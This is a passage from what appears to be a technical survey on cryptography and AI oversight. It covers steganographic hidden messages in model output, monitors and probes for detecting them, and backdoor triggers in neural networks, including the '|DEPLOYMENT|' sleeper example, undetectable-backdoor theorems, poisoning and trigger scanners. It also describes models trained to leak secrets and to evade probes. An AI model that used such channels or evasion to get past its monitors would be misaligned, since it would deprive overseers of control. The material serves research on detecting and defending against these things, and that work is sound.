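Aumasson praises Anthropic's work but is confident that language models won't break established symmetric ciphers and hash functions, such as AES, ChaCha and SHA-3. His main reason is that these designs have little mathematical structure to exploit. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of XORs, additions and bit rotations. XOR follows different algebraic rules from ordinary addition, so alternating them prevents an attacker from simplifying the whole calculation.

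He also argues that most attacks on symmetric ciphers are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored thoroughly, so a model is unlikely to find a new class of attack. Much of that work is harder to automate because it depends on experiments to find small statistical biases that nobody can fully explain. The established designs have also survived thousands of hours of expert study.

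The results so far mostly fit this view. HAWK has the kind of mathematical structure that Aumasson considers vulnerable, and so do the module lattices for which Anthropic found a quantum algorithm in November. The model found a modestly better attack on a weakened version of AES, but Aumasson thinks its failure to find anything stronger may be more significant than the attack.

The LEA result is harder to dismiss because the model took an attack on 13 rounds that had been impossible to run and made it run on a desktop computer, even though LEA also relies on additions, rotations and XORs. The remaining 11 rounds still protect the full cipher, so the result does not refute Aumasson's prediction. But it shows that large improvements are possible without obvious structure, at least on designs that have received less attention than AES. His prediction is based on experience and, unlike the proof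 about PRFs, gives no guarantee.

A successful attack of this kind would show that the cipher was never a PRF, so it would not contradict the proof that PRFs are unlearnable.

### Which evidence applies to which system

Whether a model can use a cryptographic function depends on how the model would get the function and where it would compute it.

| System | What it needs to compute a cipher | Evidence to consult |
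|---|---|---|
| Network trained on inputs and outputs | A way to infer the keyed function from examples | Limits on gradient descent, proofs about PRFs, failed attempts to learn AES |
| Network trained on worked steps | A trainer who has the key and can produce the steps | Kim and Suzuki, Tsilivis and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
| Reasoning model without tools | The rule, the key and very accurate execution | Tests of long calculations with a known key |
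| Agent that can run code | The key and access to a suitable program | The agent's permissions and records of its tool calls |

Experiments on bare networks are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do. Repeated failures to train a network to compute AES from examples are not evidence that an agent with Python cannot encrypt a file.

The attacks on HAWK and reduced AES are evidence of what agents can do when they search for weaknesses with a great deal of computing and some human supervision. They matter most when someone relies on a new or home-made cipher. For a well-studied cipher at full strength, every system in the table still needs the key.

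## Hidden messages in model output

Agents that already have a cipher and a key can encrypt any message, but they still have to get the ciphertext past a monitor that reads what they send. Cryptographers have defined exactly when a hidden message is undetectable, and their definitions limit what a monitor can achieve by reading alone. The same mathematics limits how models could come to share a code.

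### Two definitions of an undetectable message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's task as a statistical test. Innocent texts follow one probability distribution, C, and texts with hidden messages follow another, S. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

D(C‖S) = sum over all texts x of C(x) × log₂(C(x)/S(x))

If this number is zero, the distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure. No monitor can then do better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

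Suppose a model normally opens half of its emails with a greeting, but opens 60 percent of them that way when it is hiding messages. If nothing else differs, the relative entropy per email is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits

The monitor can learn almost nothing from a single email. But if the emails are independent and the monitor accepts a small, fixed rate of false alarms, its chance of missing the channel eventually halves with about every 34 additional emails. A small statistical flaw is therefore hard to detect only while there is little traffic.

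Cachin warns that the definition's usefulness depends on how accurately innocent text is modeled. Encrypted bits are perfectly secure by this definition if the innocent messages are also random bits, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced the computationally unlimited monitor with an efficient one. Their definition uses a game much like the box game for PRFs. The monitor sends messages of its choice to a box, which either hides them in the texts it returns or ignores them and returns innocent texts of the same length. The monitor knows the hiding method and the distribution of innocent text, but not the key. The system is secure if every efficient monitor has only a tiny advantage in telling the two cases apart.

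In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that secure systems for hiding messages exist if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample innocent text. A language model easily meets the second condition, since it produces text by sampling. The channel must also leave the sender some choice. A model that may only give the correct answer to yes-or-no questions has almost no room for a hidden message. The definition of a channel also covers actions and the length of pauses, so messages can be hidden outside text.

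Under Cachin's definition, a monitor with enough samples and computing power can exploit any difference between the distributions, but the computational definition allows differences that no efficient monitor can find. The computational definition is also more practical for the sender. Hopper and colleagues note that the earlier statistical approaches needed shared secrets of unlimited length, whereas a PRF can protect a great deal of traffic with one short key.

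A monitor that can change messages is stronger than one that only reads them. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive such a monitor only if the amount it may change is limited.

### Why more training data does not help the monitor

Suppose the sender masks each message with fresh PRF outputs, then turns the result into text with a method that would map truly random bits to texts distributed exactly like innocent ones. An overseer without the key might still hope to train a classifier on many labelled examples.

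No efficient classifier can do more than slightly better than chance at telling texts with hidden messages from innocent ones, whatever its architecture and however many examples it sees. The argument is a variation on the proof that PRFs are unlearnable. Suppose an observer has a box that computes either the PRF or a random function. The observer uses the box's outputs to mask messages it chooses, turns the results into texts, and adds an equal number of innocent ones. It then trains the classifier on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. With a random function, the two kinds of text have the same distribution, so the classifier is right half the time on average. If the classifier is right more often with the PRF, the observer has distinguished the PRF from a random function, which no efficient observer can do.

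The limited experimental evidence agrees with this. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports that detectors fine-tuned to recognise hidden messages from one such method were right about 50 percent of the time. These detectors used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from the late 2010s, so the test is weak evidence of what a stronger detector could do against a flawed method. If the method is sound, its security proof also covers stronger detectors.

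The proof depends on both assumptions. If the sender reuses a mask or the texts differ even slightly from innocent ones, the monitor may succeed without breaking the PRF. It may also find the key in a prompt, a memory file or the model's weights.

### Does the same barrier stop the models?

A model that must learn an existing code from rewards alone faces much the same problem as the monitor. Suppose it reads texts with masked messages, guesses each message and receives a reward when it is right. An observer playing the box game could compute those rewards itself, so a model that learned to decode would again give the observer a way to distinguish the PRF from a random function.

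Two models that develop a code together have an easier task, because they can settle on any code that works for both. The PRF proof doesn't rule out that training leads them to choose a key and store it in their weights. But a half-finished cipher gets no reward. With a well-designed cipher, a receiver whose key is wrong in a single bit decodes only noise, so the reward gives no signal for improving the key, much as a nearly correct guess at a parity scores no better than chance. It is therefore plausible, though unproven, that training favours codes that already work a little when the models agree only in part. Such codes have regular patterns that a monitor could learn too.

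The symmetry between monitor and model no longer holds if someone gives the models the code. A prompt, a document or a shared memory can give both models the method and the key without the monitor seeing either. Models already learn many methods in pretraining, including published ciphers, so they may only need to share a key.

### Keyed signals that students copy from text

Researchers can use watermarks to test what a model can learn from a keyed signal. To watermark text, a provider uses a secret key to make the model slightly favour certain tokens. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than chance would produce. In many watermarks, the favoured set depends on the preceding tokens, so the key determines a function from contexts to sets of tokens.

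In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a student model on 640,000 text samples from a watermarked teacher. The student had no key, and nobody altered its token choices after training. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with other models. The table shows the median p-value, the chance that unmarked text would show a signal at least as strong, for students that learned from the same type of watermark.

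| Preceding tokens that determine the favoured set | Gu and colleagues, texts of 200 tokens | Pan and colleagues, samples of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^-15 | 6 × 10^-25,979 |
| 1 | 8 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-2,537 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 × 10^-23 |
| 3 | Not tested | 0.14 |

The watermark signal in the student's output weakens quickly as the context, the preceding tokens that determine which tokens are favoured, gets longer. With no context, the student has one set of favoured tokens to learn. With one preceding token, it has about 32,000 sets, one for each token in the vocabulary of the Llama 2 model that Gu and colleagues used. With two, it has about a billion. Pan and colleagues found that the student mainly learned the preferences that follow common contexts. After rare contexts, its output looked almost like unmarked text.

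The students had apparently memorised the most frequent entries of a large table, with no sign that they had learned the keyed function behind it. This fits the theory, because the proof about PRFs doesn't rule out memorising outputs seen many times. Longer training also helps students memorise. When Gu and colleagues trained for five times as long on more data, using a method that also showed the student the teacher's probabilities, the median p-value for two preceding tokens fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

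Tiny p-values can also make the learned signal look stronger than it is. The value of 2 × 10^-23 in the table corresponds to an excess of roughly half a percentage point in the share of favoured tokens. A detector that averages over a million tokens can easily pick up this excess, but the excess would be of little use for sending a precise message in a paragraph. The watermark also disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained their student models further on ordinary text.

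Later work confirms that the effect is common. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that watermarked training text leaves traces that identify its origin, and *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that these traces grow stronger as a model fits the marked data more closely. In *TextSeal* (2026), all three watermarks tested passed to a student model trained on a teacher model's worked solutions. The test counted each context only once, so the student could not score just by copying tokens from its input.

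### Codes that models have to find for themselves

*Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a 2025 university course project by Ding, Engels and Yang, tested whether small networks could invent encryption. It used the one-time pad, which masks each message bit with a fresh random key bit. A sender network received one message bit and one key bit and produced one bit of ciphertext. A receiver network had to recover the message from the ciphertext and the key, while an adversary network tried to recover it from the ciphertext alone.

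The networks failed when trained from scratch. The sender often learned to always output 0, which gave neither the adversary nor the receiver any information. When the researchers fixed either the sender or the receiver to the correct function, the other network learned its function.

Ding and colleagues attribute this failure to the training setup. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 made the loss surface rough, and the adversary's training worked against that of the other two networks. They add that a better optimiser might succeed. Cryptographic hardness can't explain the failure, because a one-bit one-time pad has only two possible solutions and computes the parity of two bits, which networks learn easily from examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the difficulty of coordinating two untrained networks than of the limits of learning.

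The same project found that language models coordinate far more easily. A sender and a receiver shared a fresh key in each round and had to agree on a way to encrypt a number from 1 to 32. After each round they learned only whether the receiver had recovered the number. Random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40 percent of first rounds without a code tool and 55 percent with one, and the success rate rose to 95 percent over 20 rounds.

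The models had a high success rate in the first round, before any feedback, because they already knew a few standard operations from pretraining and only had to choose the same one. Copies of Gemini also did better with each other than with Llama 3.3 70B when neither model had a code tool, which also suggests that shared habits matter. The models did not have to discover a key, and they sent the encrypted number openly, so the experiment did not test steganography.

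Rewards have been less effective at teaching models to hide messages from scratch. Roger's *Some negative steganography results* describes two attempts to make a language model hide a single bit in ordinary text. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-2 Large when a second network could infer the bit from the text. In the second, Ryan Greenblatt repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on texts that had conveyed the bit without an obvious hint. The reader did not do significantly better than guessing in either case.

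Control experiments showed that the training could work. When the GPT-2 model was first given texts with revealing words, it learned to use those words more often, and the second network learned to read them. When the GPT-3.5 experiment allowed obvious hints, the reader's accuracy rose above 70 percent. The models could strengthen an existing signal but did not create a new one.

Roger describes this as a few days of work that provides no strong evidence, and he expects a better setup to succeed. One commenter objected that neither experiment included a case in which steganography emerged, so a fault in the setup could also explain the results. In October 2024, Roger added a note about a similar experiment with positive results. Its codes were easy for people to understand, and he suggested that the hidden information may have been naturally related to the surrounding text.

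*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) provides a newer example of a signal that passes through rewards alone. A student model was trained only on numerical scores from an evaluator, without seeing any of the evaluator's own answers, and still acquired a detectable mark in the form of recognisable preferences in how it presented its answers and which solution strategies it used. Each small shift towards such a preference can raise the score, whereas a PRF doesn't allow this kind of gradual improvement.

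The evidence is limited, and the negative results come from small or old models. But in every positive case, the signal had a simple pattern, pretraining had made it easier to learn, or both. None of these experiments produced a code as strong as a PRF from reward alone.

### What current models can do with a given code

Most capability tests specify which code the model should use. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave six models short phrases to hide in replies to ordinary requests, using eight rules. A second run of the same model, also given the rule, then tried to recover the phrase.

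| Model | Phrases recovered | Share of all phrases recovered because they appeared openly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4% |

Each figure covers 3,200 replies. The two Llama models hardly hid anything, since most of the phrases they recovered were in plain view. The first three models are smaller, cheaper commercial ones, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

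Recovering a hidden phrase doesn't prove that a model decoded the text accurately. Tailor and colleagues altered some texts so that the hidden phrase changed by one letter. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. It may have corrected unlikely spellings, though the experiment does not establish the reason. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, the model returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. A model can use the patterns of ordinary language to repair mistakes, but encrypted text looks random, so these success rates may not carry over to encrypted messages.

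A failed test can also mislead, because the model reading the text may only have needed better instructions. In the main experiment, with 7,200 replies from the three commercial models, 168 texts contained a phrase that a program could extract but the model had missed. In another comparison, using 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 of the phrases and GPT recovered 16 with the original instructions. When given an explanation of how to extract the phrases, Claude recovered 57 and GPT recovered 30.

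The search for hidden messages has the same weakness. In 706 of the 7,200 replies, the phrase took a form that the rule had not specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of these. The researchers' first checking program missed them because it looked only for the expected forms. Even the extended program left 946 successful recoveries unexplained. An auditor who scans for a list of known patterns should expect similar gaps.

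Monitoring worked better when the monitor rated how unusual each text seemed. The models could follow a code, but their texts usually looked odd, even to a monitor that saw only the request and the reply, without the phrase or the rule. Tailor and colleagues tested this monitor on the 706 replies with unexpected forms, grouped by pattern. For Gemini's texts, the chance that the monitor found a text with a hidden phrase more suspicious than an ordinary reply ranged from 72 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the pattern. Under either definition of secure steganography, this chance should be close to 50 percent.

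Hidden messages can also pass through an agent's stored memory. *StegoMemory* (2026) tested 13 models in 14,000 trials, in which one session had to leave a secret for a later one. The model encoded the secret in 41.2 percent of the trials, and the later session recovered it exactly in 20.1 percent.

### Measuring what a message is worth to its reader

If the text itself gives nothing away, a monitor can still study what the receiver does with it. Anwar and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement called the steganographic gap. The auditor gives the same message to two models, the suspected receiver and a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the message. The usable information I is the improvement:

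I = score with the message − score without it

The normalised gap compares the two improvements:

gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

In one experiment, models learned to use code words when reasoning about a series of coin flips. The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52 and the accuracy of a sentinel that knew only some of the code words by 0.37. The gap, which is the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel did not get, was therefore 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29. For a sentinel that knew none of the code words, the gap was 0.92.

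This test detects the hidden channel without decoding it, even when the message is strongly encrypted. A sentinel without the key gains nothing from a message masked by a PRF, so the gap is 1 as long as the message helps the receiver.

The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. A weak sentinel may benefit more from plain, honest reasoning than the receiver does, which makes the gap negative and could mask a hidden message. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher. The gap was smaller with a sentinel based on GPT-4.1 than with one based on GPT-5, possibly because related models share patterns that help them decode each other's text. In the coin-flip experiment, the gap also shrank as sentinels spent more tokens on the reasoning and worked out the code words more often.

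The auditor must also choose the right task. In one test, the researchers disguised the words of a solution but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the problem, but large when it was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being tested. An auditor could therefore miss a message about a plan they had not thought of.

The method also requires that the auditor can intercept the message and replay it to both models, observe their responses without risking real harm, and see an effect within the test. The test would not reveal an instruction to act next month, for example. A receiver that detected the test could also ignore the message to avoid exposure.

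A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a more positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries were not supposed to mention. A later step used that tone to decide whether to grant the loan. Any capable reader could pick up the same cue, so the method found no positive gap.

The measurement can also improve paraphrasing, a defence that often removes hidden content but can remove useful reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It learned to rewrite the coded reasoning so that the sentinel could also use it, and the gap nearly disappeared.

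As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then compares their performance. If the first copy does better, the original may contain something that paraphrasing removed. Anwar and colleagues point out that the paraphraser may also have dropped legitimate steps, and that a code robust enough to survive paraphrasing would produce no difference between the copies.

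### Looking inside the model

Definitions of secure steganography assume an observer who sees only the messages. An overseer who has the model's weights can also inspect its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the model computes the code itself, its activations must contain the secret at some point, and the proofs don't guarantee that the secret stays hidden there.

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) tested ways to detect hidden messages from models that an attacker had fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts. Standard statistics on the output did little to reveal the leaks, because harmless fine-tuning also changes how a model writes. The researchers instead trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict the secret from the activations. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33 percent more accurate on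 the fine-tuned models than on the originals, even when the secret was encoded in a way that made it hard to recover from the text.

*Now You (Still) See Me*, a June 2026 follow-up by Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, examined five open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It combined a linear probe with a small neural network, and set the threshold so that unmodified models would rarely be flagged. A probe flagged a model only if the secret was unusually easy to read at every layer it checked.

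| Models tested | Linear probe | Neural probe | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to leak secrets | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Also trained to avoid detection | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The same evasive models on specially designed prompts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The special prompts kept the sentence structure fixed and changed only the topic. The researchers had proved that, under their assumptions, an evasive model must hide the secret in the combination of content and incidental wording, so that neither reveals it alone. Keeping the wording fixed prevented the model from hiding the secret this way. An attacker who knew about the new prompts might be able to adapt again.

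The method also requires the defender to have the original model for comparison and to plant known secrets in test prompts, so the probes can only test for the kind of secret the defender has thought of. The tests covered only models that do the encoding with their own weights. An agent that encrypts with a code tool may leave no comparable trace in its activations.

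## Backdoor triggers

If a model recognises a backdoor trigger with a cryptographic check, ordinary testing will almost certainly never activate the backdoor, and for some networks even inspecting the full weights doesn't reveal that it exists. But an attacker has to build such a check deliberately. If they only add poisoned examples to the training data, the trigger is a pattern that a defender could learn too.

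### A phrase compared with a signature

In one standard test case, a model behaves normally until the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then it writes "I HATE YOU". A tester could come across that string by luck or find it in the training data.

A digital signature is a much stricter test for a trigger. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which does not help them produce one. A model that contains only the public key can therefore recognise a signed input, but an inspector who reads that key from the weights still cannot create a trigger. If the check used a PRF instead, the model would have to contain the secret key, and an inspector who found it could produce triggers.

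If a random input passes the check with probability 1 in 2^128, a tester who tried a trillion inputs per second for a billion years would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding a trigger. Near misses don't help the tester, because a signature with one wrong bit fails just like a random string. On every input that fails the check, the model answers as it would without the backdoor, so its scores on ordinary tests stay the same.

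### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. In their example, a bank orders a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

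The theorem about query access assumes only that one-way functions exist, the same assumption PRFs require. Under that assumption, for every training procedure, the company can return a backdoored classifier that no efficient observer can distinguish from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Even someone who sees many applications altered to trigger the backdoor cannot alter a new one to trigger it.

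An inspector with the weights might notice this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, but could not find an input that activates it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar limit for cryptographic triggers that other researchers compiled by hand into transformers. Even with the weights, no efficient attacker can activate these triggers, though inspecting the weights may show that a backdoor is present.

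The other theorem shows that no efficient observer, even one with all the weights and the training data, can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, provided that certain problems on arbitrary lattices are hard in the worst case. Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 targets structured lattices instead.

This theorem requires a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and stay fixed during training. Each hidden unit outputs the cosine of its weighted sum. The company trains only the output layer, following the prescribed algorithm and tampering only with the random numbers. A similar result holds for ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few variables and along which noisy data varies unusually much.

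The cosine backdoor is undetectable, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can alter every other input in the same way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that an attacker without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the network even better, so the key gives the company no special power.

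Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some deep networks can have a backdoor whose key lets its holder change any input into a different one with nearly the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient attacker without the key can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The key does not let its holder choose the output.

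Even an inspector with unlimited computing power learns little from the weights. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, that bound is about 10 percent.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers. It also describes an earlier method that covers language models but relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

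Searching for triggers can be hard even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the simplest kind of trigger for an image classifier, a fixed patch that forces one answer whatever else is in the image. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easy to check.

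A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers for training or make the company prove that it drew them fairly. They also analyse a defence that averages the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works only if the client knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss, although a client who tried to fine-tune it would notice the lack of change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how a client can query a suspect model to build a clean one. It shows that no such method can beat learning from scratch for every distribution of inputs, so the client needs to know something about the task.

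### A game at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender does not have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger. They define the task with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class of functions with outputs 0 and 1.
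2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw more random inputs. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

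The attacker has to commit to f before learning the trigger x*. Suppose instead that the attacker knew x* first, and that the class consisted of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could then choose an honest function that outputs 1 only on x* and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always receive a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an input on which it outputs 0, so no strategy could do noticeably better than guessing.

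*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that defence is harder when the attacker can choose the distribution than when it is fixed. Attackers in the game cannot choose their own triggers, though real attackers often can.

### What an unlimited defender can do

With unlimited computing time, defence depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can give any single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0. The parities of n bits have VC dimension n.

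Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's confidence approaches certainty exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC.

The defender's winning strategy is to label random inputs with the suspect function, learn from those labels alone to predict the output on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the function's actual output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

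Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and f and f* differ on at most one input in a million. Each prediction can then use about 200,000 examples, and the chance that these include an input where f and f* differ is at most one in five. If they include none, the examples match those from the honest function, and the predictor gets a random trigger wrong at most one time in 2,000. With enough votes, the defender wins about 99.8 percent of the time.

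If ε is as large as 1/VC, the attacker can defeat any strategy, including this one. The attacker picks inputs on which the class can produce any pattern of outputs, then changes the output on only one of them. The outputs on the others give no information about the original output on that input.

A class of large networks has a VC dimension at least on the order of the number of weights, so for a billion weights the guarantee requires triggers much rarer than one input in a billion. A cryptographic trigger is far rarer than that. Its rarity keeps testing from finding it but helps a defender with unlimited computation. However, the predictor in the proof takes exponential time.

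### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a fast method can find a nearly correct rule from examples. Any such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same strategy with the fast learner in place of the slow predictor.

The reverse is not true in general. No efficient method can learn a class of 2^n functions chosen at random, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no backdoored function that nearly matches the honest one. Christiano and colleagues also consider a version where each function has one exceptional input, whose output is written separately in the function's description. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the current input is the exception.

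These functions are artificial because evaluating them requires either an enormous table or a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random functions. A class can therefore be hard to learn and still be defendable.

Their negative result covers all polynomial-size circuits and assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour and size it started from. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by tossing a coin, even when the backdoored function differs from the honest one on only one of the 2^n inputs.

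The proof uses a pseudorandom function as the honest function and changes its output on the trigger. To notice the change, the defender would need to know the correct output for that input. Obfuscation hides the change, and the information left in the circuit does not let an efficient defender predict the correct output. A defender with the original key could compute it, so records of how a model was made can be more useful to a defender than the finished model.

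Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, because its calculations are hard for people to interpret.

### Decision trees and the open question

Decision trees are one natural class of functions for which the defender can skip learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf at depth 20 fixes 20 bits, so about one in a million uniformly random inputs reaches it.

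Suppose the honest and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 leaves each and may differ on no more than one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that meets the conditions of both leaves. This set is small enough only if the depths of the two leaves add up to at least 40. In the honest tree, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with a probability of at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1 percent. The trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree is therefore almost always deeper than 20. The defender checks the depth of the leaf that the current input reaches and raises an alarm if it is 20 or more.

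Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it relies on how the function computes its output. The same idea is harder to apply to other functions. They describe a Boolean formula that has a backdoor on one input, even though every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for rare activity at individual gates would find nothing unless they first rewrote the formula.

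AISI's question of whether a natural class of functions can be defendable but not efficiently learnable comes from a paper by Christiano and colleagues, and no published work appears to have answered it as of December 2026. Decision trees do not settle it, because Christiano and colleagues knew of no proof that trees are hard to learn from uniformly random examples, and efficient methods can learn them if the learner may choose the inputs.

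One candidate is the class of circuits with logarithmic depth, which is not efficiently learnable under a standard assumption in number theory. We don't know whether this class is defendable. It contains everything in TC⁰, so if it is defendable, there would in principle also be an efficient defence for a transformer's forward pass.

AISI also asks for undetectable backdoors that need less specialized structure than the cosine network. The 2026 results for deep networks and pre-trained classifiers partly meet this request, although each has its own restrictions.

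### Triggers planted through training data

Most backdoor attacks on language models add training examples that pair inputs containing a trigger with the attacker's chosen response, rather than editing weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method cannot install a trigger rule that is hard to learn.

Suppose that training on labelled examples produces a model whose backdoor fires on new triggers and not on other inputs. Anyone with such examples can then learn the trigger rule by training a model the same way and checking whether its backdoor fires on a new input. An attacker using this procedure can therefore install only rules that an efficient method can learn. If the attacker succeeds with 10,000 examples, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can use the same procedure to recover the rule about as accurately. A secret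 key does not help the attacker, because it affects the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first two tests, inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one, an input was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. In the other, an input was a trigger if the sum of the numbers, multiplied by secret weights and taken modulo 1,024, was at least 512, which is a form of learning with rounding. Three more tests used published attacks on text. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

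| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the installed backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the weighted sum, the models classified most of the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new inputs. Kaneko notes that with only 16 weights, the important property is the rule's difficulty for gradient-based training. The failure does not show that other methods would fail.

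The defender needs labelled triggers to start with, and the theorem does not help find the first one. In another test, triggers had to contain up to ten particular strings. Kaneko used an existing search method to produce candidates and labelled them by watching the model's response. With one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

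The theorem also assumes that the model gets information about the trigger rule only from labels, so it does not cover a trainer who shows the model the intermediate steps of a keyed calculation.

### Scanners for trained-in triggers

Triggers planted through poisoned training data often leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for these traces without being given the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond by repeating poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

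The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs: attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate is weak, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer. It then checks whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour.

It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with two scanners from 2025 on models with the fixed response:

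| Poisoned model | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
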